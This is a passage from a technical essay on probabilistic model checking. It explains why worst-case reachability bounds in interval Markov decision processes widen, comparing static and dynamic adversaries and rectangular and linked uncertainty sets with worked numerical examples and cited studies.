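The bounds also widen when the system has further to go. Consider a random walk that starts $d$ steps from both the top and the bottom of its range. At every position, it moves up one step with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 and otherwise moves down one step. We want to bound the probability that it reaches the top before the bottom, with no time limit.

Moving up is always better for reaching the top, so the maximising adversary chooses 0.51 at every position and the minimising adversary chooses 0.49. If $p$ is the chosen probability, the walk reaches the top first with probability

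$$\frac{1}{1+\big((1-p)/p\big)^d}.$$

| Distance $d$ to each end | Average steps for a fair walk | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 625 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.96 |

A fair walk takes $d^2$ steps on average to reach an end. Over 100 steps, an up-probability of 0.51 shifts an unobstructed walk upwards by 2 positions on average, much less than the random spread of about 10. Over 10,000 steps, the shift is 200 positions and the spread is about 100, so the bias nearly determines which end the walk reaches. Each adversary makes the same choice at every position, so the bounds would be the same if one unknown parameter governed the whole walk.

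Both general limits are much larger than the true width here. At $d=10$, with $\varepsilon=0.02$, the limit $1-(1-\varepsilon)^K$ is already 0.87 after 100 steps. The limit $\varepsilon\,\mathbb E[N]$ is about 2, which is uninformative because the width cannot exceed 1. Both limits allow for a single step deciding whether the walk reaches the top, but in this walk being two positions higher changes the chance of reaching the top by only about 0.1. Each step therefore adds about $0.02\times0.1=0.002$ to the width, and 100 steps add about 0.2. At first the width grows in proportion to the distance, and therefore to the square root of the average number of steps.

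To keep the width at 0.20 when the ends are 100 steps away, the engineer would have to narrow the interval to between 0.499 and 0.501. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the original interval takes about 18,000 samples at each position, and the narrower one takes about 1.8 million.

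## Does it matter that the adversary may choose afresh at every step?

Robust value iteration lets the adversary pick a new distribution every time the system returns to a state. This freedom may seem to explain why the bounds widen. A real machine's failure probability rarely jumps between its extremes from one day to the next, so an adversary that can make it jump seems unrealistically strong, and a longer horizon gives it more chances to do so.

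The earlier examples don't support this explanation. In both the possible leak and the random walk, each adversary makes the same choice at every step, so the bounds would be just as wide if neither could change its choice. The freedom to change never affects infinite-horizon reachability bounds if the uncertainty set is rectangular. It can affect finite-horizon bounds, and in one small example it doubles their width.

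### Two kinds of adversary

A static adversary keeps one distribution for each state and action, while a dynamic adversary may choose again at every visit and may take the whole history into account. According to Suilen and colleagues, these terms are Iyengar's, and Nilim and El Ghaoui called the same two models time-stationary and time-varying.

*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) compares two readings of the intervals in interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs with only one action per state. The "once-and-for-all" reading matches the static adversary, and the "at-every-step" reading matches the dynamic one. Under the first, a possible system is a Markov chain with the same states as the interval model. Under the second, the chain may split a state into several copies, each with its own probabilities within the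 intervals, so the probabilities can change from one visit to the next.

Which adversary is realistic depends on where the intervals come from. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) associates the static reading with intervals learnt from data, where the true probability is one unknown number, and the dynamic reading with intervals that come from grouping states. For example, a drone that enters the same cell near opposite edges on two visits has a different chance of leaving it each time.

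A dynamic adversary can always copy a static one by repeating the same choice, so the static bounds never lie outside the dynamic bounds. The only question is whether they are strictly tighter.

### Why the bounds agree over an infinite horizon

For a rectangular set and a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, static and dynamic adversaries give the same lower and upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching the target set $G$.

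Several research communities arrived at versions of this result. Iyengar proved one for expected rewards, according to Suilen and colleagues. For interval Markov chains, Bart and colleagues showed that for any chain in which the adversary chooses afresh at every step, there are two chains in which it chooses once and for all, one at least as likely to reach the target and one at most as likely. Algorithms that assume a single choice therefore also give correct reachability bounds when the adversary chooses at every step. Bart and colleagues presented the theorem as filling a gap, but Weininger and colleagues credit the equivalence to a 2013 paper by Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska.

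Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, proved a more general version. Their imprecise Markov chain is a set of transition matrices that must be closed, convex and rectangular but need not come from intervals. They compared Markov chains with a fixed transition matrix, arbitrary processes whose probabilities may depend on the whole history, and a third model that defines probabilities through betting. All three give the same bounds on the probability of ever reaching the target and on the average time to reach it.

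Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. With no deadline, the situation at a state is the same on every visit, so the choice that is best on the first visit remains best and the adversary gains nothing by changing it.

For the lower bound, this intuition turns into a short proof, which Krak and colleagues give for imprecise Markov chains. Let $\underline V(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching $G$ from $s$ that a dynamic adversary can achieve. Outside $G$ it satisfies

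$$\underline V(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,\pi(s))}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\underline V(s').$$

A static adversary can pick a distribution that attains the minimum at each state and keep it forever. Because the set is rectangular, these choices form a model in the set. The reachability probabilities of a fixed Markov chain are the smallest non-negative solution of its own version of these equations. Since $\underline V$ is also a non-negative solution for the chosen model, that model reaches $G$ from $s$ with probability at most $\underline V(s)$. The probability can't be lower, because a dynamic adversary could make the same choices, so the static adversary achieves exactly $\underline V(s)$.

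The same argument fails for the upper bound because of ties. Suppose the adversary can either send the system from $s$ straight to the target or keep it at $s$. The highest probability of reaching the target is 1, and both choices attain the maximum in the equation, since keeping the system at $s$ leaves it in a state with value 1. But if the adversary keeps it there at every step, the system never reaches the target.

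Discounting removes the ties. Suppose that the process continues at each step only with probability $\gamma<1$, so that delay lowers the probability of reaching the target. Grand-Clément proves that a fixed choice is then optimal for the adversary. An interval credal set has finitely many corners, and the adversary needs to choose only among them, so there are finitely many fixed choices. At least one of them must therefore be optimal for values of $\gamma$ arbitrarily close to 1. At each of those values it does at least as well as any dynamic adversary, so the same is true in the limit, where the process never stops early.

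The last step needs a finite number of corners. Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, describe a set with infinitely many. From the starting state, the system moves to the target with probability $1/n$, moves to a trap with probability $1/n^2$ and otherwise stays put, where $n$ can be any whole number from 2 upwards. The set also contains all mixtures of these distributions and the option of staying put for certain. The probability of reaching the target is

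$$\frac{1/n}{1/n+1/n^2}=\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which gets as close to 1 as one likes. No model attains 1, because the limit of these models is a system that never moves. The static and dynamic upper bounds are still both 1, but there is no single worst model to show an engineer. With intervals of $[0, 0.5]$ for the target and $[0, 0.25]$ for the trap, the adversary could set the trap's probability to zero and attain 1 exactly.

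The equivalence also allows a direct search for a fixed worst model. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that alternates between solving the linear equations of one fixed model and switching to a better corner of the credal sets. In the paper's experiments, the method needed far fewer rounds than its theoretical worst case.

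### When the controller also chooses

If the policy isn't fixed in advance, the best guaranteed probability of reaching the target is the same against a static adversary as against one that chooses afresh at every step. Against a static adversary, the controller could watch the system, learn the true probabilities and adapt, which is useless if they may change at any moment, but this doesn't improve the guarantee. Weininger and colleagues prove this by turning the interval MDP into a two-player game in which the controller picks actions and the adversary picks corners of the credal sets. Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

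Learning the model doesn't raise the guaranteed value, because under some fixed model even the best controller for that model can't exceed that value. A learning controller may still do better than the guarantee when the true model is less unfavourable.

A robot example from the same paper shows that the bounds can be wide even when each comes from a model with constant probabilities. The robot moves on a grid of six cells, and an unknown force pulls it towards two of them. When it follows the best route, its probability of reaching a target cell lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Most of the gap comes from one cell on the way. In some models the robot gets stuck there forever, and in others it escapes with probability 0.6 at each attempt and then certainly reaches the target.

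### A four-step example where they differ

With a deadline, the adversary's best choice at a state can depend on how much time is left. Suppose the system moves from state $s$ to $a$ with probability $p$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise to $c$. From $a$, it reaches the target in exactly two more steps. From $c$, it moves to the target or back to $s$, each with probability 0.5. We want to bound the probability that it reaches the target within four steps.

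The system may be at $s$ at the start, with four steps left, and again after passing through $c$, with two steps left. On the first visit, the maximising adversary prefers $a$, because that route takes three steps and always succeeds. On the second visit, the route through $a$ is too slow, but $c$ still offers a chance of 0.5. A dynamic adversary therefore uses $p=0.9$ first and $p=0.1$ later, which gives

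$$0.9+0.1\,\big(0.5+0.5\times0.9\times0.5\big)=0.9725.$$

A static adversary has to use the same $p$ on both visits. The probability is then

$$p+(1-p)\big(0.5+0.5\,(1-p)\times0.5\big),$$

which rises with $p$ and so is highest at $p=0.9$, where it equals 0.9525.

The lower bound differs more than the upper bound. The minimising dynamic adversary uses $p=0.1$ first and $p=0.9$ later, which gives 0.5725. A static adversary can get no lower than 0.7525, by using $p=0.1$ on both visits. The width is therefore 0.40 against a dynamic adversary and 0.20 against a static one.

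| Horizon | Static bounds | Dynamic bounds | Static width | Dynamic width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.550 to 0.950 | 0.550 to 0.950 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.753 to 0.953 | 0.573 to 0.973 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.798 to 0.998 | 0.798 to 0.998 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.889 to 0.998 | 0.808 to 0.999 | 0.109 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.977 to 1.000 | 0.961 to 1.000 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Infinite | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

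The bounds differ only when the horizon is even and at least four. Each return to $s$ takes two steps, so with an odd horizon the system is never at $s$ with exactly two steps left, the only time switching would help the adversary.

An engineer can check for such switches while running robust value iteration. If the greedy procedure puts the successors of each state in the same order in every round, the adversary makes the same choices throughout, so the static and dynamic bounds are equal for that horizon. If the order changes, the static upper bound lies between the dynamic upper bound and the probability under any fixed model. In the four-step example, evaluating only the model with $p=0.9$ shows that the static upper bound is between 0.9525 and 0.9725.

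Finding the exact static bound is harder because the recursion doesn't apply. Over a finite horizon, we can draw a separate copy of every state for each step, so that the system visits each copy at most once. The dynamic adversary chooses freely at every copy, so its choices form a rectangular set, while the static adversary has to make the same choice at all copies of a state, so its choices form a linked set. With a static adversary, the reachability probability becomes a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities, and the values that maximize it may lie inside their intervals instead of at the ends.

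### How large the difference can be over long horizons

The difference between the static and dynamic upper bounds tends to zero as the horizon $K$ grows. Let $\overline V_\infty$ be the infinite-horizon upper bound, and take a fixed model that attains it. Let $d_K$ be the probability that this model first reaches the target after step $K$. The model reaches the target within $K$ steps with probability $\overline V_\infty-d_K$, so the static upper bound is at least that high. The dynamic upper bound is at most $\overline V_\infty$, since allowing more steps cannot lower the probability of reaching the target. The two bounds therefore differ by at most $d_K$, which tends to zero.

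The static and dynamic lower bounds for $K$ steps differ by at most $\underline V_\infty-\underline V_K$, where $\underline V_K$ is the dynamic bound and $\underline V_\infty$ is its limit as $K$ grows. This is because the fixed model that attains $\underline V_\infty$ reaches the target within $K$ steps with probability at most $\underline V_\infty$, so the static bound is at most $\underline V_\infty$. The difference between the two bounds therefore also goes to zero as $K$ grows.

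What counts as a long horizon depends on the system. For the leak with an upper limit of 0.001, $d_K$ is still 0.37 after 1,000 steps, because many failures come later. The true difference is zero, so $d_K$ can be much too pessimistic. It is most useful when the outcome under the worst model is settled well before the deadline. In that case, an engineer who suspects that implausible switching causes a wide bound can rule this out without solving the static problem.

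### Properties that depend on the past

Changing the choice at a state can help the adversary whenever the property depends on something the current state doesn't record. With a deadline, as in the four-step example, the missing information is the time.

The effect is larger for events at an exact time. Suppose a system leaves state $x$ for $y$ with a probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, otherwise stays at $x$, and moves on from $y$ after one step. It is at $y$ after exactly two steps if it first stays and then leaves. A static adversary can raise the probability of this, $(1-p)p$, to at most 0.25, by choosing $p=0.5$. A dynamic adversary can choose $p=0.1$ and then $p=0.9$, which gives 0.81. The lower bounds are 0.09 for the static adversary and 0.01 for the dynamic one, so the width rises from 0.16 to 0.80. Krak and colleagues note that fixed chains and history-dependent processes can give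 different bounds on what happens more than one step ahead, even though they agree on whether the system ever reaches a target.

Some properties without a deadline also depend on the past. Suppose a robot must inspect rooms A and B. On each trip from its charging station, it breaks down with probability 0.1 and otherwise visits one of the rooms, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, before returning. We want to bound the probability that it inspects both rooms before breaking down.

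Once the robot has seen one room, the maximising dynamic adversary sends it to the other with probability 0.8 on each trip, so the robot succeeds with probability $0.8/0.9$. The first trip reaches one of the rooms with probability 0.9, so the overall probability of success is 0.80. A static adversary can't favour whichever room the robot hasn't seen yet. Its best choice is to give each room a probability of 0.45, and the robot then succeeds with probability 0.74. The lower bounds are 0.45 for the dynamic adversary and 0.49 for the static one.

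For such tasks, verification tools usually add the missing memory to the state by combining the model with an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the task is done. "At the station, having seen A" and "at the station, having seen nothing" then become different states, and robust value iteration lets the adversary choose different probabilities in each. The resulting bounds, 0.45 and 0.80 in this example, are valid for a robot with constant probabilities but wider than they need to be.

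Weininger and colleagues found that letting the adversary choose afresh at every step can raise the maximum probability of a property from 0 to 1. Suppose a system moves from $x$ to either $y$ or $z$ with a completely unknown probability and then returns to $x$. The property requires it to alternate between $y$ and $z$ forever, visiting $x$, $y$, $x$, $z$ and so on. With any fixed probability, the system breaks this pattern sooner or later, so the property holds with probability 0. A dynamic adversary can send the system to $y$ and $z$ in turn, so the property holds with probability 1.

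The same authors also prove the equivalence for Rabin conditions, a large class of infinite-horizon properties that refer directly to the model's states. A Rabin condition requires the system to visit some states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. The equivalence also holds for safety and for the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding danger. For the latter, it is enough to treat every dangerous state as one that the system can't leave.

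Without a deadline, the adversary also needs no extra memory to minimize or maximize the average arrival time. In the four-step example with its deadline removed, the system takes between 3.05 and 3.82 steps on average to reach the target, whichever adversary it faces.

A controller with memory can cause the same problem as a property with memory. If a fixed policy behaves differently after different histories, the adversary may do better by varying its choices with the history too. This matters when the controller can't see the full state and must rely on memory. Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that the static and dynamic values can differ in that case, even for a rectangular set.

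### Freedom between states

The equivalence also depends on the set being rectangular. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two models, one that always moves the system to the first state and one that always moves it to the second. The adversary may also mix the models, but must use the same mixture at both states. The system starts in the first state and earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays where it is. An adversary who alternates between the models makes it move at every step, so it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the system could earn at most 10, and its expected earnings under any fixed mixture are at least about 4.99.

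In this example the adversary commits to a mixture before seeing the current state, because an adversary that saw the state first could ignore the link between the states. A rectangular set has no such link, and a fixed choice at each state can do as much harm as any that changes over time.

For infinite-horizon reachability, assuming that the transition probabilities are constant therefore doesn't narrow the bounds on its own. The same bounds also cover systems whose probabilities drift within their limits. The worst fixed model may still combine the upper limit at one state with the lower limit at the next, even if the same physical quantity, such as friction or wind, governs both. To exclude that model, the engineer has to restrict which choices can occur together at different states.

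## How much of the widening comes from ignoring links between transitions?

When one unknown quantity governs several transitions, the width of an interval bound has two parts. The linked width is the spread in reachability probability over the possible models, and it remains even if the engineer uses every link. The excess width comes from combinations of transition probabilities that the links rule out but the interval model allows.

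Let $L$ be the linked set and $R$ its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To build $R$, we collect the distributions that the models in $L$ use at each state and action, and then allow every combination of them. Since $R$ contains every model in $L$, its upper bound is at least as high as the linked one and its lower bound at least as low. For a fixed policy, the width over $R$ is therefore

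$$\overline V_R-\underline V_R=\underbrace{(\overline V_L-\underline V_L)}_{\text{linked width}}+\underbrace{(\overline V_R-\overline V_L)+(\underline V_L-\underline V_R)}_{\text{excess}},$$

where no term in brackets is negative. The excess can make up the whole width or none of it, even in two systems with exactly the same intervals.

### Rounds of heads and tails

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reaches its target only if three events happen in a row, with probabilities $p$, $1-p$ and $q$. If $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7, the highest possible probability of reaching the target is 0.175, at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.7$. The interval model gives 0.294 because it allows $p=0.6$ for the first event and $p=0.3$ for the second.

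Suppose this game repeats in rounds over a long horizon, and the third event has a known probability of 0.01. Each round takes three steps, and the system fails if all three events happen in the same round. $p$ never changes. The true chance of failure per round is $0.01\,p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.3$ and highest at $p=0.5$, so it lies between 0.0021 and 0.0025. In the interval model, the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6 and the probability of tails is between 0.4 and 0.7, so the chance of failure per round lies between 0.0012 and 0.0042.

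| Rounds | Linked bounds | Interval bounds | Linked width | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.061 to 0.072 | 0.035 to 0.119 | 0.011 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.190 to 0.221 | 0.113 to 0.344 | 0.032 | 0.199 |
| 300 | 0.468 to 0.528 | 0.302 to 0.717 | 0.060 | 0.354 |
| 1,000 | 0.878 to 0.918 | 0.699 to 0.985 | 0.040 | 0.246 |
| 3,000 | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.973 to 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

After 300 rounds, the engineer who uses the link knows that the failure probability is about one half, while the engineer who ignores it knows only that it is between 0.30 and 0.72. Ignoring the link accounts for about 86% of the interval's width from the first round to the thousandth. The excess width is therefore present from the start, and repetition magnifies it along with the real uncertainty.

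The adversary in this interval model makes the same two choices in every round, so forcing it to keep its probabilities constant over time would not narrow the bounds.

Over an infinite horizon, the excess can be the entire range from 0 to 1. Heck and colleagues give a chain that reaches its target with probability 1 for every value of $p$, although the interval model's bounds are 0 and 1. This can happen in a two-state loop where the system moves from $x$ to $y$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to the target, and from $y$ back to $x$ with probability $1-p$ and otherwise to the target. If $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1, no single value keeps the system in the loop forever, but the interval adversary can keep it there by using $p=1$ at $x$ and $p=0$ at $y$.

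### Two random walks with the same intervals

In the random walk described earlier, the maximising adversary chooses an up-probability of 0.51 at every position, and the minimising adversary chooses 0.49. Both choices are still allowed if one unknown $p$ governs all the positions, so adding this link does not narrow the bounds. With the ends 50 steps away, the bounds are 0.12 and 0.88 with or without the link.

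A small change to the link reverses this result. Suppose the walk starts at 0, ends at 50 or −50, and moves up with probability $p$ at odd positions and $1-p$ at even ones. From any even position, two moves up in a row have probability $(1-p)p$, and two moves down have probability $p(1-p)$. These are equal, so the walk is fair when viewed every second step, and it reaches 50 before −50 with probability exactly 0.5, whatever $p$ is.

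Both walks have the same interval model, because $1-p$ also lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Its width of 0.76 is entirely linked width for one walk and entirely excess for the other, and no analysis of the intervals alone can distinguish the walks.

### When links make no difference

Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019), in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?*, give a condition that separates the two walks. They study parametric Markov chains, whose transition probabilities are formulas in one or more unknown parameters. Let $P_p(s,s')$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and let $V_p(s')$ be the probability of reaching the target from $s'$ when the parameter is $p$ everywhere. A state $s$ is locally increasing if

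$$\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial P_p(s,s')}{\partial p}\,V_p(s')\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every allowed } p.$$

For a state with two successors, this means raising $p$ never moves probability towards the successor with the lower chance of reaching the target. If every state is locally increasing, the probability of reaching the target rises with $p$, and treating the transitions as independent does not widen the bounds. It also does not widen them if every state is locally decreasing.

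The reason is simple when the transition probabilities are linear in $p$, as $p$ and $1-p$ are, and no transition disappears within the allowed range. In the model that uses the highest $p$ everywhere, the condition implies that lowering $p$ at one state can't raise the average value of that state's successors. The maximising adversary therefore can't do better by choosing a lower $p$ at any state, so this linked model attains the upper bound over $R$. The model with the lowest $p$ attains the lower bound in the same way.

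The condition must hold at each state separately, so it isn't enough for the overall probability to rise with $p$. Suppose failure needs an event of probability $p$ and then one of probability $1-p/2$, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6. The product rises with $p$ throughout, from 0.255 to 0.42. But the second event becomes less likely as $p$ rises, so the interval adversary can use a high $p$ for one event and a low $p$ for the other, which widens the bounds to 0.21 and 0.51.

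If there are several parameters, the worst-case direction for each one must be the same in every state, though it can differ between parameters. The worst case then occurs with every parameter at one of its limits.

Spel and colleagues' algorithm checks for this pattern by using the chain's structure to rank its states, without computing a formula for the reachability probability. They tried it on ten sets of benchmark models and found monotonic parameters in six. One of the six was a gambler's random walk with a single shared parameter. The check took 21 seconds on a version with 65,121 states, while computing the exact formula didn't finish in four hours. For the other four sets, 100 sampled parameter values were enough to show that the models weren't monotonic. Shared parameters therefore don't prove that the bounds are too wide, and it makes sense to look for conflicting directions before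 running a harder analysis.

The algorithm can also return "unknown". Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) explain in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* that deciding monotonicity exactly is as hard as checking a reachability bound for every parameter value. Their tool merges some of the states that have the same reachability probability under all parameter values, which often speeds up the algorithm's less demanding check.

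### How large the excess is in bigger models

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, compared the two treatments on models with up to tens of thousands of state-action pairs. They drew 200 random settings of the unknown parameters and built the interval model from the lowest and highest value of each transition probability across these settings. They also searched for a single policy that did well in all 200 settings, keeping each setting intact.

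One of their examples models a drone flying past obstacles in an uncertain wind. The wind may push it left or right into an obstacle, but is unlikely to do both. In one version, the best policy for the interval model guaranteed a success probability of 0.050, while the policy optimised for the settings that keep the links between transitions had a success probability of at least 0.444 in every such setting. On a small model of a consensus protocol, both methods gave 0.967.

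The drone's 0.444 was computed from 200 sampled wind settings, so it is not a worst case over all possible winds. When Rickard and colleagues drew new settings, the policy fell short of 0.444 in about 10% of them, while the interval policy fell short of its 0.050 in about 0.1%. Some of the apparent excess in the interval bound therefore protected against winds that the 200 draws had missed.

An interval model built from data can also be larger than the rectangular extension, because estimating each transition probability separately ignores information from related transitions. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, study a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command gets through is a known combination of the two channels' unknown reliabilities. Data from one position therefore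 constrain the reliabilities, and so constrain the chances at every other position.

In a rover model with about 190,000 states, estimating each transition's interval separately from 100,000 simulated runs gave bounds of 0 and 0.797 on the probability of success. When Schnitzer and colleagues used the reliabilities that transitions share to tighten every interval, the same runs gave bounds of 0.488 and 0.515. The adversary in the tightened model still picks each transition's probabilities separately, but this freedom can account for at most the remaining width of 0.027. Ignoring the links when estimating the intervals therefore accounts for at least 0.77 of the original width of 0.797.

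### Finding the cause of a wide bound

An engineer with a wide bound can start by plotting the lower and upper bounds against the horizon. If the lower bound stays at 0 while the upper bound rises, the upper bound may be counting probability that leaks out of a set of states that is actually closed, which the closed-set test described earlier can check. If both bounds climb towards 1, failure is nearly certain. If the gap between them levels off, whether the system fails is decided early.

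The plot doesn't show whether the width is excess. The interval width peaks at 0.43 after about 420 rounds of heads and tails, and the linked width peaks at 0.06 after about 440. The two curves have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in height.

Ignoring links can explain a vacuous bound even in a model that fails the closed-set test. Suppose a parcel goes at random to one of two warehouses, each with probability 0.5. Exactly one warehouse has a fault that destroys the parcel with probability 0.001 per day, but nobody knows which. The probability of losing the parcel within 5,000 days is 0.497, whichever warehouse has the fault. The interval model allows a fault in both or in neither, so its bounds are 0 and 0.993. It contains no closed set of safe states, yet the parcel has an even chance of staying safe forever.

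The next step is to search among models that respect the links. The engineer fixes the policy, picks a value for each parameter, solves the resulting Markov chain and repeats this for many values. The lowest and highest results form an inner estimate, $\underline V_{\text{in}}$ and $\overline V_{\text{in}}$, which lies inside the linked bounds:

$$\underline V_R\ \le\ \underline V_L\ \le\ \underline V_{\text{in}}\ \le\ \overline V_{\text{in}}\ \le\ \overline V_L\ \le\ \overline V_R.$$

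If the inner estimate from the search is nearly as wide as the interval bounds, the excess must be small. For the walk with one shared $p$, it is enough to calculate the results at $p=0.49$ and $p=0.51$. They match the interval bounds exactly, so only a narrower range for $p can tighten the bounds.

A narrow inner estimate inside wide bounds is harder to interpret, because the width may be mostly excess or the search may have missed the worst models. In the 300-round example, an engineer who tries only $p=0.3$ and $p=0.6$ finds a highest failure probability of 0.514, but the true maximum is 0.528, at $p=0.5$, between the two values tried.

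Random sampling becomes less likely to find the worst case as the number of parameters grows. If the worst case has 20 parameters all near one end of their ranges, a uniform random draw puts every one of them in the worst tenth of its range with probability $10^{-20}$. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that makes the result worse, usually does better. According to *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), it works especially well in monotonic models, where it moves quickly toward the worst-case corner of the parameter ranges. In other models it can stop at a point that is worse than those nearby but not the worst overall.

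If 1,000 random parameter draws all give a failure probability below 0.6, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of future draws from the same distribution would exceed 0.6. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, develop guarantees of this kind for new environments, including when each sampled environment is known only through intervals. Such a guarantee is useful when the parameters really vary at random, but it does not bound the worst case. It means little if the parameter is an unknown constant and the engineer chose the sampling distribution for convenience.

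To prove that the width is excess, the engineer needs a bound that holds for every linked model and is tighter than the interval bound. In the 300-round example, a line of algebra is enough, since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25. For larger chains, Heck and colleagues find a candidate worst case with gradient descent, then use a method called parameter lifting to prove that no parameter value is worse by more than a small tolerance. In general, though, Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case over an arbitrary linked set can be NP-hard even for a fixed policy, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating it is NP-hard too.

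The engineer can also shrink all the intervals around their current estimates and recompute the bounds, to imitate the effect of more data. In the 300-round example, four times as many samples would narrow the range of $p$ to between about 0.375 and 0.525. The interval width would fall from 0.41 to 0.21 and the linked width from 0.060 to 0.023, so the excess would still make up about 89% of the interval width. Without using the link, the engineer would need about 50 times as many samples to bring the interval width down to 0.06, which is the width the link gives with the data already collected.

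If shrinking the intervals barely changes the width, more data of the same kind won't solve the problem. For the possible leak with an upper limit of 0.001, halving that limit lowers the upper bound after 5,000 steps only from 0.993 to 0.918, and makes no visible difference after 50,000 steps. The engineer then needs a shorter horizon or outside knowledge that the leak can't happen.

When shrinking the intervals, the engineer should keep lower limits of zero at zero, because raising them would assume that the transition exists, which the data may not support. The experiment imitates new data only for intervals that come from sampling, not from grouping states. Even for sampling intervals, the resulting bounds are a forecast and not a guarantee, because real data would also move the centres of the intervals.

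This assumes that the links are real. If the tails in the 300-round example had their own probability, unrelated to $p$, the bounds of 0.30 and 0.72 would be correct and the narrower ones could be wrong. Data can sometimes reveal a false link. For example, if the heads give a range of 0.30 to 0.40 for $p$ and the tails give 0.50 to 0.60, no single $p$ fits both. Schnitzer and colleagues note that if the link is real and all the intervals hold together with 99.9% confidence, such a contradiction has a probability of at most 0.1%, so it is strong evidence against the link. The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence for the link, because with little data the ranges are wide and almost any link will fit.

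## Do tighter one-step sets slow the widening?

Restricting which choices can occur together at different states makes the uncertainty set non-rectangular, and robust value iteration then no longer gives exact bounds. An engineer can often tighten the bounds and keep value iteration exact by removing impossible distributions from the credal set at each state. Separate limits on each successor's probability allow many of these impossible distributions. An uncertainty set built state by state stays rectangular however tight it is, so the backward recursion still works and only the inner problem changes.

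### Limits on groups of successors

In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) study continuous systems pushed at every step by a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. An engineer divides the system's possible positions into regions and the possible disturbances into cells with known probabilities. The engineer then works out which regions the system might land in for each combination of starting region, action and disturbance cell.

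Their example has six regions in a row and five equally likely disturbance cells. From region 1, a disturbance in the first cell takes the system to region 1 or 2, one in the second takes it to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which takes it to region 5 or 6. Which of the two regions it reaches depends on its exact position and the exact disturbance.

In the ordinary interval MDP, every region has a lower limit of 0, because no cell is certain to lead to any one region. The upper limit is 0.2 for regions 1 and 6, which only one cell can reach, and 0.4 for the others. These limits allow the distribution $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0)$. The real system can't produce this distribution, because the fifth cell has probability 0.2 and always leads to region 5 or 6.

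A two-layer interval MDP also limits the total probability of non-overlapping groups of regions, here regions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The lower limit for a group is the total probability of the cells that always lead into it, and the upper limit is the total probability of the cells that can. Regions 5 and 6 must now receive at least 0.2 between them, which rules out the distribution above. But the model still allows 0.4 on region 2, 0.4 on region 3 and 0.2 on region 6, which leaves nothing for regions 4 and 5 even though the fourth cell always leads to one of them.

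A multi-interval MDP allows groups to overlap, so the engineer can put limits on all five neighbouring pairs. This also rules out the second distribution, but the same probability can still count towards two limits. Placing 0.2 on region 5 satisfies the lower limits for both regions 4 and 5 and regions 5 and 6, whereas in the real system the fourth and fifth cells together send a probability of 0.4 to regions 4 to 6.

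A set-valued MDP avoids the double counting by keeping the cells separate. Each cell occurs with its known probability of 0.2, and the adversary decides only how to split that 0.2 between the two regions the cell can reach.

Suppose the probability of failing later is 1 from region 1 and falls by 0.2 with each region, reaching 0 from region 6. One round of value iteration then gives the following bounds at the starting region.

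| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Two-layer | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Multi-interval | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Set-valued | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The two-layer and multi-interval bounds happen to agree for these values. If the system were instead certain to fail from regions 2, 3 and 6 and certain not to fail from the others, the upper bound would be 1 in the interval and two-layer models and 0.8 in the other two models.

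The widths in the table also show how far apart the adversaries can steer the system. Their average next positions differ by 2.6 regions in the interval model and by 1 region in the set-valued model. If every region in a long corridor had the same pattern of successors, the average positions could be 26 regions apart after ten steps in the interval model and 10 regions apart in the set-valued one.

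### Why set-valued models are never looser

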